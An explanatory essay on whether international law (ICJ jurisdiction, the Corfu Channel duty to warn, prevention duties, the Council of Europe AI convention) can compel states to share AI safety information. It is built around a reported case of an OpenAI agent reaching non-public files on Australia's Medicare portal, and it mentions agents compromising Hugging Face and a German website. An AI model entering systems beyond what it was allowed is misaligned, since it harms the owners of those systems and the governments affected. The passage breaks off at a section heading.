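# International procedures that compel cooperation and information sharing on AI safety

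## What compulsion means between states, and what is shared on AI safety today

In international law, a compulsory procedure is one that a single state can start against another, and carry through to a result, without the other's fresh agreement. Arbitration under a treaty can work this way, as can a case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, or an inspection that one treaty member can demand on another's territory. Such procedures exist in trade, the law of the sea and chemical weapons control. None appears to exist yet for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), although governments increasingly want safety information that others hold, meaning which dangerous tasks a system can perform, how it did in tests, what safeguards surround it and what has already gone wrong. Much of this information sits with frontier developers,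 the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. A government elsewhere has to ask a foreign company or a foreign state, and either can refuse. Whether a legal procedure could prevent such a refusal depends on how compulsion works between states, which differs considerably from how it works inside one.

### Consent given in advance

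No international court can hear a case against a state without that state's consent, whereas a national court doesn't need a defendant's consent. States are legal equals with no legislature above them, and a court they create has only the powers they give it. In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor declined to give an advisory opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, because Russia, then outside the League of Nations, had not agreed to any such proceeding. The ICJ follows the same rule. Every member of the United Nations is automatically a party to the ICJ's Statute, but another state can sue it there only if it has also consented to the court's jurisdiction. Only states can be parties to a case, so a company such as OpenAI can neither sue nor be sued at the ICJ.

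A state can consent to a court's jurisdiction long before a dispute arises. Two states may agree to send an existing dispute to a court, but they may also put a compromissory clause in a treaty, which sends later disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. Or a state may file a declaration under the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the ICJ's Statute, accepting the Court's jurisdiction over its legal disputes with any other state that has done the same, often with reservations. Once a clause or declaration is in place, the claimant can file a case, and it can proceed without the respondent agreeing again. The respondent can argue that its consent does not cover the dispute, but the court decides that question too.

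The Tehran hostages case shows how this mechanism works. Iran and the United States had both joined protocols to the Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations that gave the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about the conventions. In November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy, the United States filed a case. Iran's new government objected by letter and never appeared. The Court proceeded without it, and in May 1980 held that Iran had broken its obligations and must release the hostages. The Shah's government had given the consent, but it still bound the revolutionary government because the consent belonged to the state.

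"Compulsory" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The procedure holds a state to a promise it made earlier, perhaps when it could not foresee who would invoke the promise or why. A state can usually withdraw the promise for future cases, but not for one that has already begun. The United States, which had won its case in 1980, left the consular protocol in 2005 and announced its withdrawal from the diplomatic one in 2018.

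### Talks, notice, documents and inspectors

"Make them cooperate" can mean several different things, and a state that has agreed to one of them has not agreed to the rest.

The mildest form of compulsion is a duty to attend talks. A state that must consult or negotiate has to meet the other side and deal with it in good faith, but it need not reach agreement and may well disclose nothing useful. The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that their delegations were mismatched. Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. A meeting of that kind is a poor place to compare test results, even if both sides have goodwill.

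A more demanding duty is to notify other states of an incident, including when and where it happened and perhaps what the notifying state believes caused it. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted a convention requiring such notice for nuclear accidents. A duty to notify needs a definition of "incident" and a deadline, because without them the state that holds the information decides for itself whether the duty applies. Even when notice is prompt, the recipient has to rely on the sender's account.

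Documents allow the recipient to check that account. In AI, these would be evaluation reports, logs of what a system did, descriptions of safeguards and internal messages about a failure, many of them written before anyone expected a dispute. Developers and governments guard these documents most closely, since a record of how a model broke into a computer system may help somebody repeat the break-in. A government can also hand over only what it has, so if a private company holds the documents, the government needs a power under its own law to obtain them.

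Inspection goes furthest, because outsiders look for themselves instead of relying on what the other side chooses to share. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a challenge inspection on another's territory at short notice. An AI equivalent would presumably involve access to a model, its logs and the computers that run it, and inspectors might learn very little from visiting a building.

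### Duty, procedure and enforcement

If a treaty says a state "shall notify" its neighbours of a serious AI incident and the state does not, it has broken a binding duty. But a ruling on the breach is available only if the state has accepted a binding procedure for settling disputes. The 1986 nuclear accident convention, for example, obliges its members to notify, but allows each of them, on joining, to opt out of its clause on arbitration and the ICJ. If a member that has opted out fails to notify its neighbours, they can still accuse it of a breach, but they cannot use the convention to take it to arbitration or the ICJ.

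A state that has broadly accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice can still lawfully withhold information if no rule requires it to share it. Some procedures are compulsory only in that a state cannot stop them. In compulsory conciliation, one state can start the process alone and a panel will recommend a settlement, but neither side has to accept it.

Enforcement is a separate problem, because a state may be ordered to hand over documents and still refuse. In the Tehran case, the United States had a clear duty to rely on and a court with jurisdiction, and it won, but Iran did not comply. The hostages came home in January 1981, after Algeria had brokered a deal. The ICJ has no police. Under the UN Charter, if a state fails to comply with a judgment, the other party may turn to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have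 a veto. States still obey many judgments for reasons of reputation and reciprocity.

Political statements fall outside this scheme. They can create expectations, and a government that ignores a statement it signed may be embarrassed, but they create no legal duty for a court to apply.

### The Medicare portal incident

A recent case shows why a government might want such a procedure. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as visiting websites and running code. OpenAI learned of the episode in August, and the Australian government heard of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions an Australian government data portal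 as one of several websites that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into.

A legal duty would have affected the two parts of the twelve weeks differently. In the first part, which lasted until some point in August, OpenAI did not know what had happened. A rule requiring notice within, say, three days of discovery would have changed nothing in that period, and only a duty to monitor agents properly could have shortened it. In the second part, which lasted until 10 September, OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not. This took between ten and about forty days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and a notification deadline would have shortened it.

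Beyond notice, Australia would also want to know what the agent had been told to do, which files it opened, whether copies survive and where, which safeguard failed, and whether the same agent had tried other Australian systems. That information is in the logs and internal reports of a US company, which Australia cannot bring before the ICJ. Australia could bring a claim only against the United States, and only if the United States had consented to the forum and itself owed Australia a duty, such as supervising the company or giving a warning. National law offers another route that targets the developer directly, such as an Australian inquiry or the European Union's AI Act.

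The case is mild because Australia and the United States are allies and Canberra eventually got word. Twelve weeks of silence after a similar incident between the United States and China would be far more dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom the same Straits Times article quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and thought it unclear how either government would then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

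### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have at least begun to address that scenario. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's statement that the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. The two leaders met again in Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry's version uses "AI".

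Neither version gives much detail on how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on details. In The Straits Times, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would operate the channel on each side. A duty to notify cannot work until these points are settled.

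The November talks in Shenzhen did not settle them in public. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises the fairly concrete aims that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had set out beforehand: to share best practices for testing advanced models, to keep human judgment in control and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The leaders met on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The White House had still not published its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments have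 agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, with its scope and operation unclear. In September they had agreed to establish one. The weaker wording may be only a reporter's paraphrase, but it gives no sign that the channel was working by late November. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The most specific result of the Shenzhen talks is an unwritten agreement on military use. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed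 to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how it will work. However it works, the agreement would not give either country a right to information about the other's systems.

Under international law, an agreement between states does not have to be a formal treaty to be binding. In 1994 the ICJ held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement between Bahrain and Qatar. A lawyer could argue that the September summit also produced a binding agreement, but this would be hard to establish because press accounts describe two separate statements and no signed text on AI, and the statements do not specify what either side must report. Under the published terms, if China or the United States stayed silent after an incident, the other could only protest or call off the next round of talks.

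### Statements that others have signed

Australia and all other third countries are outside that channel. However, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched the call on 21 September, eleven days after the Australian government learned of the Medicare files. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders support it, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask developers to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also invite UN members to explore a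 new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

On paper, the call covers all four forms of cooperation, or comes close. But it creates no duty, names no thresholds and sets up no agency, so a government or company that ignores it breaks no rule. The United States and China, where most of the information is, have not signed, and neither have Britain and France. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has welcomed the initiative, and it remains open to further signatures. For now, its value is as evidence that a sizeable group of governments wants incident reports and verification. They have said so in writing and could propose a binding treaty text.

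France took a different approach and included companies. It led a statement, released by the Canadian prime minister's office on Monday 9 November, that Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain support, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Global News reports that the signatories promise more information sharing and early-warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a description that fits what happened to the Medicare portal. They also intend to build a public repository of AI risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models.

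By signing the statement, OpenAI has endorsed the kind of warning that Canberra did not receive over the summer. However, the statement is non-binding, and the repository will hold only non-sensitive information, whereas the logs of an intrusion into a government health portal are highly sensitive. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text itself, but that it had no means of enforcement and nobody to follow it up, and that voluntary standards had failed before. A signatory that withheld a warning would face criticism from the others only if they found out.

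The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is no more binding, and it is a domestic agreement. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, and called it "morally binding". By law, the security agreements that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. In the one-page Accord, the companies say that they "believe" each of them "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. A former CFIUS official writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because they make it impossible to show that a company has failed to comply. A company that skips the audits breaks no law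 or executive order. No foreign government is a party, so Australia could not invoke the Accord even if the wording were stronger. The companies use "will" only once, near the end, where they commit to meeting one another regularly to establish standards and best practices.

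## Which existing legal duties to inform and cooperate could cover AI

None of these statements creates a legal duty that a government could rely on, so Australia's lawyers would have to turn to older law not written for AI. Most of it is customary international law, meaning rules that states generally follow and regard as binding. Custom binds even states that have signed no treaty, which makes it an attractive basis for claims against the United States and China. For example, Foster (2025) notes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the United States will still owe customary duties on climate change once its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect. However, these customary duties may not cover AI. Courts developed them in disputes over mines, pulp mills and roads, and no international court appears to have applied them to an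 AI system.

### When a state answers for a private developer

The agent belonged to OpenAI, so a claim against the United States would need to link the company's conduct to the state. In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, set out when conduct counts as a state's own. A state answers for its own organs, for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, and for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Control is hard to show. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show effective US control of the operations in question. Ordinary regulation of an AI company falls far short of effective control.

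A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. In the Tehran case, the ICJ did not attribute the militants' initial attack on the embassy to Iran, but it attributed the continuing occupation to Iran once the country's leaders had endorsed it. The United States has no obvious reason to endorse an intrusion into an ally's health insurance files.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which presents work by the non-profit Partnership on AI, concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That seems right for an agent that a company runs for its own purposes, but less convincing for one that a ministry or an army deploys, since the software is then a tool of a state organ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem, discusses such a case,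 in which a state's defensive system interferes with another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Attribution might then be fairly simple, and the main question would be whether the rule at issue requires intent.

Australia would do better to base a claim over the Medicare portal on the United States' own failure to act. International courts accept that kind of claim. Foster reports that the ICJ, in its July 2025 climate opinion, said a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private emissions. Because the state answers for its own lack of care, the claimant has to show that the state owed a duty of care, but not that the company acted on the state's behalf.

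### The duty to warn of a known danger

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the ICJ, which ruled on the merits in April 1949. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel closely and its lookouts would have seen the minelaying. Since Albania knew of the minefield, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. It did neither, and the Court held it responsible, by eleven votes to five, for the explosions and the loss of life.

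This duty arises when a state knows of the danger. The Court refused to presume that a state knows of every unlawful act on its territory just because it controls that territory. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence of Albania's knowledge, since a claimant can rarely gather direct proof inside another state. Albania also had time to act between the first sighting of the ships and the explosions. A state that learns of a danger only after the damage is done has no such opportunity, unless the danger continues.

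Whether the duty extends to software depends largely on which part of the Court's reasoning a later court would emphasise. The Court based the duty on three principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The first two concern sailors and shipping, but the third is not limited to the sea or to physical damage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers, applies the third principle to cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for that state. The group had no authority to make law, and governments disagree about whether the principle applies to cyber operations.

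Australia, one of the two governments in the Medicare case, has said that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. The United States, the other government, told a UN expert group in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show a general obligation of due diligence. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against knowingly allowing their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. Just Security writes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory.

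Australia would also have to identify the right that the intrusion infringed, and sovereignty is the natural candidate. According to EJIL: Talk!, the *Tallinn Manual* recognises violations of sovereignty on two grounds, infringement of territorial integrity and interference with inherently governmental functions. An agent that disabled a benefits system would plausibly interfere with such functions. It is harder to argue that an agent violated sovereignty by merely opening files, and some governments doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace at all. Because the rule binds states, Australia would have to argue that the United States must warn of private conduct that would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out.

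A state may learn of a danger that began in another state. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, ask whether such a third state must also give warning, for instance when its sensors show that two other countries' satellites may collide. They argue that this duty is emerging and that states should owe it to the international community as a whole, but they acknowledge that no comprehensive treaty compels third states to share such information. The question could matter for AI if, for example, British evaluators discovered that an American model had entered Australian systems. Under current law, Australia could ask Britain for the information but would struggle to establish a right to it.

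### The duty to prevent harm, and to notify before it happens

The rule on preventing transboundary harm applies at an earlier stage than a warning, when a state can still assess a risky activity and tell those it may affect. Its classic source is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land in Washington State, and the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

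The ICJ has since used this rule to require a sequence of steps from states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on their shared river without first informing the joint river commission. The Court traced the rule of prevention to Corfu Channel and held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Argentina received no redress beyond the finding of breach, and the mill that had already opened kept operating.

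The Court's 2015 judgment in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua supports a customary duty to notify. Before starting an activity that could affect a neighbour's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the neighbour and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. Dasgupta and Gupta read *Pulp Mills* as including notification in the customary duty of prevention, but that case is weaker authority because Uruguay's detailed duty to notify came from a 1975 treaty with Argentina.

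Each step depends on the one before. The Court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty by building a road along the San Juan River without an adequate prior assessment, and then saw no need to decide whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. Nicaragua's own dredging programme carried no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to assess it or to notify Costa Rica. A government that wants information from a secretive neighbour may therefore win a ruling that the neighbour failed to assess a risk, but not a ruling that it should have disclosed the risk.

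The climate opinion explains what due diligence requires. In a working paper with the same title as her article, Foster identifies seven elements. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant in making them work. It must actively seek the scientific information needed to assess risk, and take account of international standards, its own capabilities and the precautionary approach. It must also carry out impact assessments, and notify and consult other states. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state has to do. Applied to AI, these elements would count strongly against a government that hosts the most capable developers and has the means to test their systems but does not test them.

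It is uncertain whether these duties apply to AI. The ILC's separate 2001 articles on prevention, which Dasgupta and Gupta describe, cover only activities that risk significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". They would probably cover an AI agent that shut down a power grid, but probably not one that copied a database. The ILC articles are not a treaty, and older practice extends beyond air and rivers. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada relied partly on a general duty to prevent and reduce harm, though that damage was still physical.

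The procedure also assumes that a state can predict what an activity will do and to whom. Uruguay knew which country its activity could affect, because that country lay across the river. A general-purpose agent with internet access may reach systems almost anywhere, and a government could hardly consult every country before each release. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. The procedure is also harder to apply when responsibility is spread along an AI supply chain, as in Tran's example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model.

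The climate opinion partly answers that objection. Greenhouse gases also come from countless sources and harm people far away, and the ICJ held that the duty to prevent harm still applies when the conduct is this diffuse. It also treated the main customary duties on reducing emissions as obligations *erga omnes*, which are owed to all states, so any state may complain of a breach, as Foster explains. But the opinion concerned the climate system, a shared resource about which governments have collected scientific evidence for decades. The general duty of care probably transfers to AI more easily than the environmental procedures do. A court could consider whether the United States took reasonable steps to prevent a known kind of intrusion without also holding that customary law requires a model evaluation, or that Australia was entitled to see one. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ left the contents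 of an impact assessment to national law, so even if the duty to assess extended to AI, the host government would have a good deal of control over what its assessment contained.

### What the duty to cooperate requires

The second customary duty in the climate opinion sounds closer to what a government seeking safety information would want. It requires "sustained and continuous" cooperation between states to protect the environment. According to Foster, the Court regarded this duty as especially important where states can protect a shared resource only by working closely together. States must try in good faith to find suitable forms of collective action, taking account of each other's situations and capabilities. For climate change, that includes cooperating on concrete emission reduction targets or on a method for determining what each state should contribute.

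A state can fulfil the duty without concluding a new treaty, and joining one does not necessarily fulfil it. The Court also suggested that full compliance with the climate treaties indicates substantial compliance with customary law. A state outside those treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way would bear the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden of proof. If so, a claimant could benefit considerably, because the state that holds the information would have to justify itself. But there is no widely accepted AI treaty against which to measure the conduct of a state that has not joined.

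The ICJ's advisory opinion is not binding, although courts and governments will treat its account of customary law as authoritative. The duty to cooperate that it describes also concerns the environment. The UN Charter commits members to cooperate on economic, social and health problems, but in terms so broad that a government can claim to comply while disclosing very little. A flat refusal to discuss a serious cross-border AI incident might still be a breach. A tribunal can apply the duty more easily when a treaty spells it out, as one did in the MOX Plant case before the law of the sea tribunal in 2001.

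### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes the bolder argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. The paper accepts that experts disagree about the probability, and relies on the view that it is not zero. It treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a state should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when the harm could be serious and irreversible. The paper derives the duty to act from human rights law, because the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. In its view, the principle and the duty together oblige states to regulate AI before anyone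 can prove how dangerous it is.

Under this argument, unlike under the prevention rule, a claimant would not have to wait for an assessment that confirms a significant risk. This helps when the developer has the best evidence and governments have little. The claimant also would not have to attribute a private developer's conduct to the state, because the duty falls on the state itself and covers its failure to control such developers.

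Precaution is the less secure of the two foundations. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. In a 1998 dispute over the European ban on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body wrote that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but the case concerned deep-sea mining. According to Foster, the ICJ used precaution in its climate opinion to help determine what due diligence requires. That supports the claim that a state that already owes a duty of care may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. It does not support the broader claim Druzin and colleagues need, that uncertainty about AI creates a duty where none existed.

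The right to life is firmly established, but mainly as a duty towards people within a state's own jurisdiction. Australia would be invoking it against the United States on behalf of people in Australia. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, considers that a state must respect the lives of people abroad when its activities affect them directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has ratified that treaty but has long denied that it applies outside American territory. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

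Regional courts disagree about whether a state's human rights duties extend to people it harms abroad. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that people abroad can come within a state's jurisdiction if it controls activities on its territory that cause them environmental harm. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a climate case that young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others, that control over emissions did not give the other states jurisdiction over people in Portugal. The Inter-American reasoning would suit AI fairly well if more courts adopted it, since a state can regulate a developer at home more easily than the developer's victims abroad can protect themselves. At present it offers little against the United States, which has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

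Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would establish only a duty to regulate. A government could perhaps meet that duty by setting rules for its developers and inspecting them confidentially, without sharing any information with other governments. A claimant would also need to show that domestic regulation cannot protect foreigners unless their governments receive the information they need to defend themselves. That is quite plausible for an intrusion that has already begun, but less plausible for a request to see a developer's unreleased evaluation results.

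### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, deals with the technology directly. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Article 24 of the convention requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and private actors. Article 25 is more relevant to safety information. It requires the parties to exchange, "as appropriate", relevant and useful information on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector.

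Unauthorised access to health insurance files could fall within Article 25 because of its implications for privacy. But the words "as appropriate" let the state that has the information judge whether to send it, and the article sets no deadline and lists no reportable incidents. Article 24 reports concern a government's measures, so a party could file an adequate report without describing any failed safeguards.

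The convention's exclusions reduce the duty further. A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, although it must still act consistently with international law. National defence is outside the convention's scope. Security agencies want many of the capabilities that most worry foreign governments, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private actors, a state may either apply the convention's main obligations or take other appropriate measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Norway chose to apply the obligations, Ukraine chose other measures,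 and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

If parties disagree, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of the parties. A party cannot take another to court or arbitration under that clause alone.

The convention isn't in force either. By 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force at least three months later. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. No other ratification seems to have followed by early December, and even if enough had followed soon after 23 October, the convention could not have entered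 into force before February 2027. Australia took part in the negotiations as an observer, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, but is not listed among the signatories.

### Applying the duties to the Medicare incident

Australia therefore cannot invoke the convention. The argument from precaution and the right to life is also a poor fit, because Australia knows only of access to non-public files, which is far from a threat to human survival. A claim for failure to cooperate would be premature unless the United States refused to discuss the incident, and no public information suggests that it has. The remaining options are the duty of prevention and the duty to warn, which concern different parts of the summer.

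To claim that the United States should have prevented the intrusion, Australia would have to show that such an event was foreseeable before 18 June 2026 and that reasonable regulation before then would have made it less likely. The timing of comparable incidents weakens the argument that it was foreseeable. EJIL: Talk! lists several, but the best known, in which OpenAI agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face, came in July. Agents had taken over a German website in the spring, but the public heard of that only in September. The US government may have known more than the public, and specialists had warned about agents for some time, but a general warning that agents may misbehave is weaker evidence than a record of similar break-ins.

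The same claim would be stronger for an incident in 2027. On 16 October three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten practices for handling significant actions that an AI agent takes without being instructed to. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that they include detection, response and reporting. They apply to incidents during training and evaluation. Although the practices are voluntary, Australia could cite them as evidence that the American government knew of the risk and had identified reasonably available measures. Australia would still have to persuade a court that reading files is significant harm, and that the duty of prevention extends to harm without physical consequences.

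Australia's best claim rests on the duty to warn and covers the period between OpenAI's discovery in August and the notice to Canberra on 10 September. By then the danger was real, and Hugging Face had shown that it extended beyond one government portal. Australia would argue that American officials knew a system operating from their territory had entered an Australian government portal, that copies of the files or similar agents might still pose a danger, and that the officials had time to warn Australia. It would not need to prove that the United States controlled the agent or that customary international law requires AI impact assessments.

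The weakest point is whether any American official knew of the intrusion before 10 September. Public accounts do not establish when Washington learned of it, and OpenAI's knowledge does not automatically count as the government's. In Corfu Channel the Court could infer Albania's knowledge from its coastal lookouts, but governments do not watch companies' internal logs as Albania watched its coast. The White House has since called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. If they tell Washington, officials will more often have the knowledge that triggers a duty to warn others, whereas a government that receives no reports can more easily deny that it knew.

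Australia would also have to overcome the American position on due diligence in general. Australia's own published position refers only to internationally wrongful acts, and an intrusion by a private actor may not be one. If Australia succeeded on every point, a court could declare that the United States should have warned it sooner. Australia has had the warning since 10 September but still lacks OpenAI's logs, and a duty to warn would probably not oblige the United States to hand them over.

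## Finding a court or tribunal with jurisdiction

To obtain even a declaration of that kind, Australia would need a court or tribunal that could hear its claim without new consent from the United States. Governments have accepted several such forums in advance, but each covers only certain states and certain subjects, and a dispute about an AI system must fall within both limits.

### The optional clause

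Declarations under the optional clause offer the broadest route, because they can cover any question of international law, including the customary duties to warn and to prevent harm. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counts 74 declarations, from fewer than 40 per cent of UN members, and 58 contain at least one substantive reservation. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still has a declaration. According to the United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, France ended its acceptance in January 1974, and in October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its own. China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration a previous Chinese government had made in 1946. No state can therefore use this route against the United States or China, which host the leading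 developers.

The claimant needs a declaration too, and each side can rely on the other's reservations. Spain sued Canada in 1995 after Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas. The ICJ held that it could not hear the case because Canada had excluded disputes over this kind of fisheries enforcement ten months before the boarding. The Court accepted that states sometimes make reservations because they doubt that their conduct is lawful. A government that hosts AI developers could likewise exclude disputes about AI, even shortly before a claim arrived.

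Britain and Canada can change the terms on which they accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after learning of a planned claim but before it is filed. The UK Government (2017) excluded any claim for which the other state had not given written notice at least six months before filing, and reserved the right to change its terms with immediate effect. In *International Court of Justice*, Duncan (2017), the minister responsible, announced the change to Parliament after a case the Marshall Islands had brought over nuclear disarmament, and said that the notice period would leave room for diplomacy. The Government of Canada (2023) adopted nearly identical wording two months after Iran sued it. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction just one day before filing, and only for the kind of dispute it was about to bring.

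Penny argues that the two terms together leave Canada's acceptance compulsory in name only. A claimant has to announce its case, and Canada then has six months to exclude it. Some scholars think the Court might refuse to honour such a withdrawal, but Penny considers that unlikely, since the Court has held that a state may reserve the right to withdraw at once. The political consequences might deter a government more than the law does, because other governments would be suspicious if it cancelled its consent just after an ally had asked about a dangerous AI system.

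Japan's ICJ declaration does not require a claimant to give notice (Government of Japan, 2015). Japan can amend or end the declaration at once, but a claimant that files first keeps its case. Australia used this route against Japanese whaling in 2010 and won in 2014. In 2015 Japan excluded disputes over living marine resources, a change its Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains by citing the law of the sea convention. Neither country excludes disputes about computers or national security in general. So if a Japanese developer's AI agent entered an Australian government system, and the Japanese government knew but gave no warning, Australia could ask the ICJ to rule on the duty to warn.

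It could not do the same to Britain or Canada, because both exclude disputes with other Commonwealth members. Germany or the Netherlands could try to bring a claim against Britain after giving six months' notice. Few frontier developers are British, but such a claim might still be worth making because Britain's AI Security Institute tests other countries' models and holds results that foreign governments would like to see.

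### Clauses in treaties

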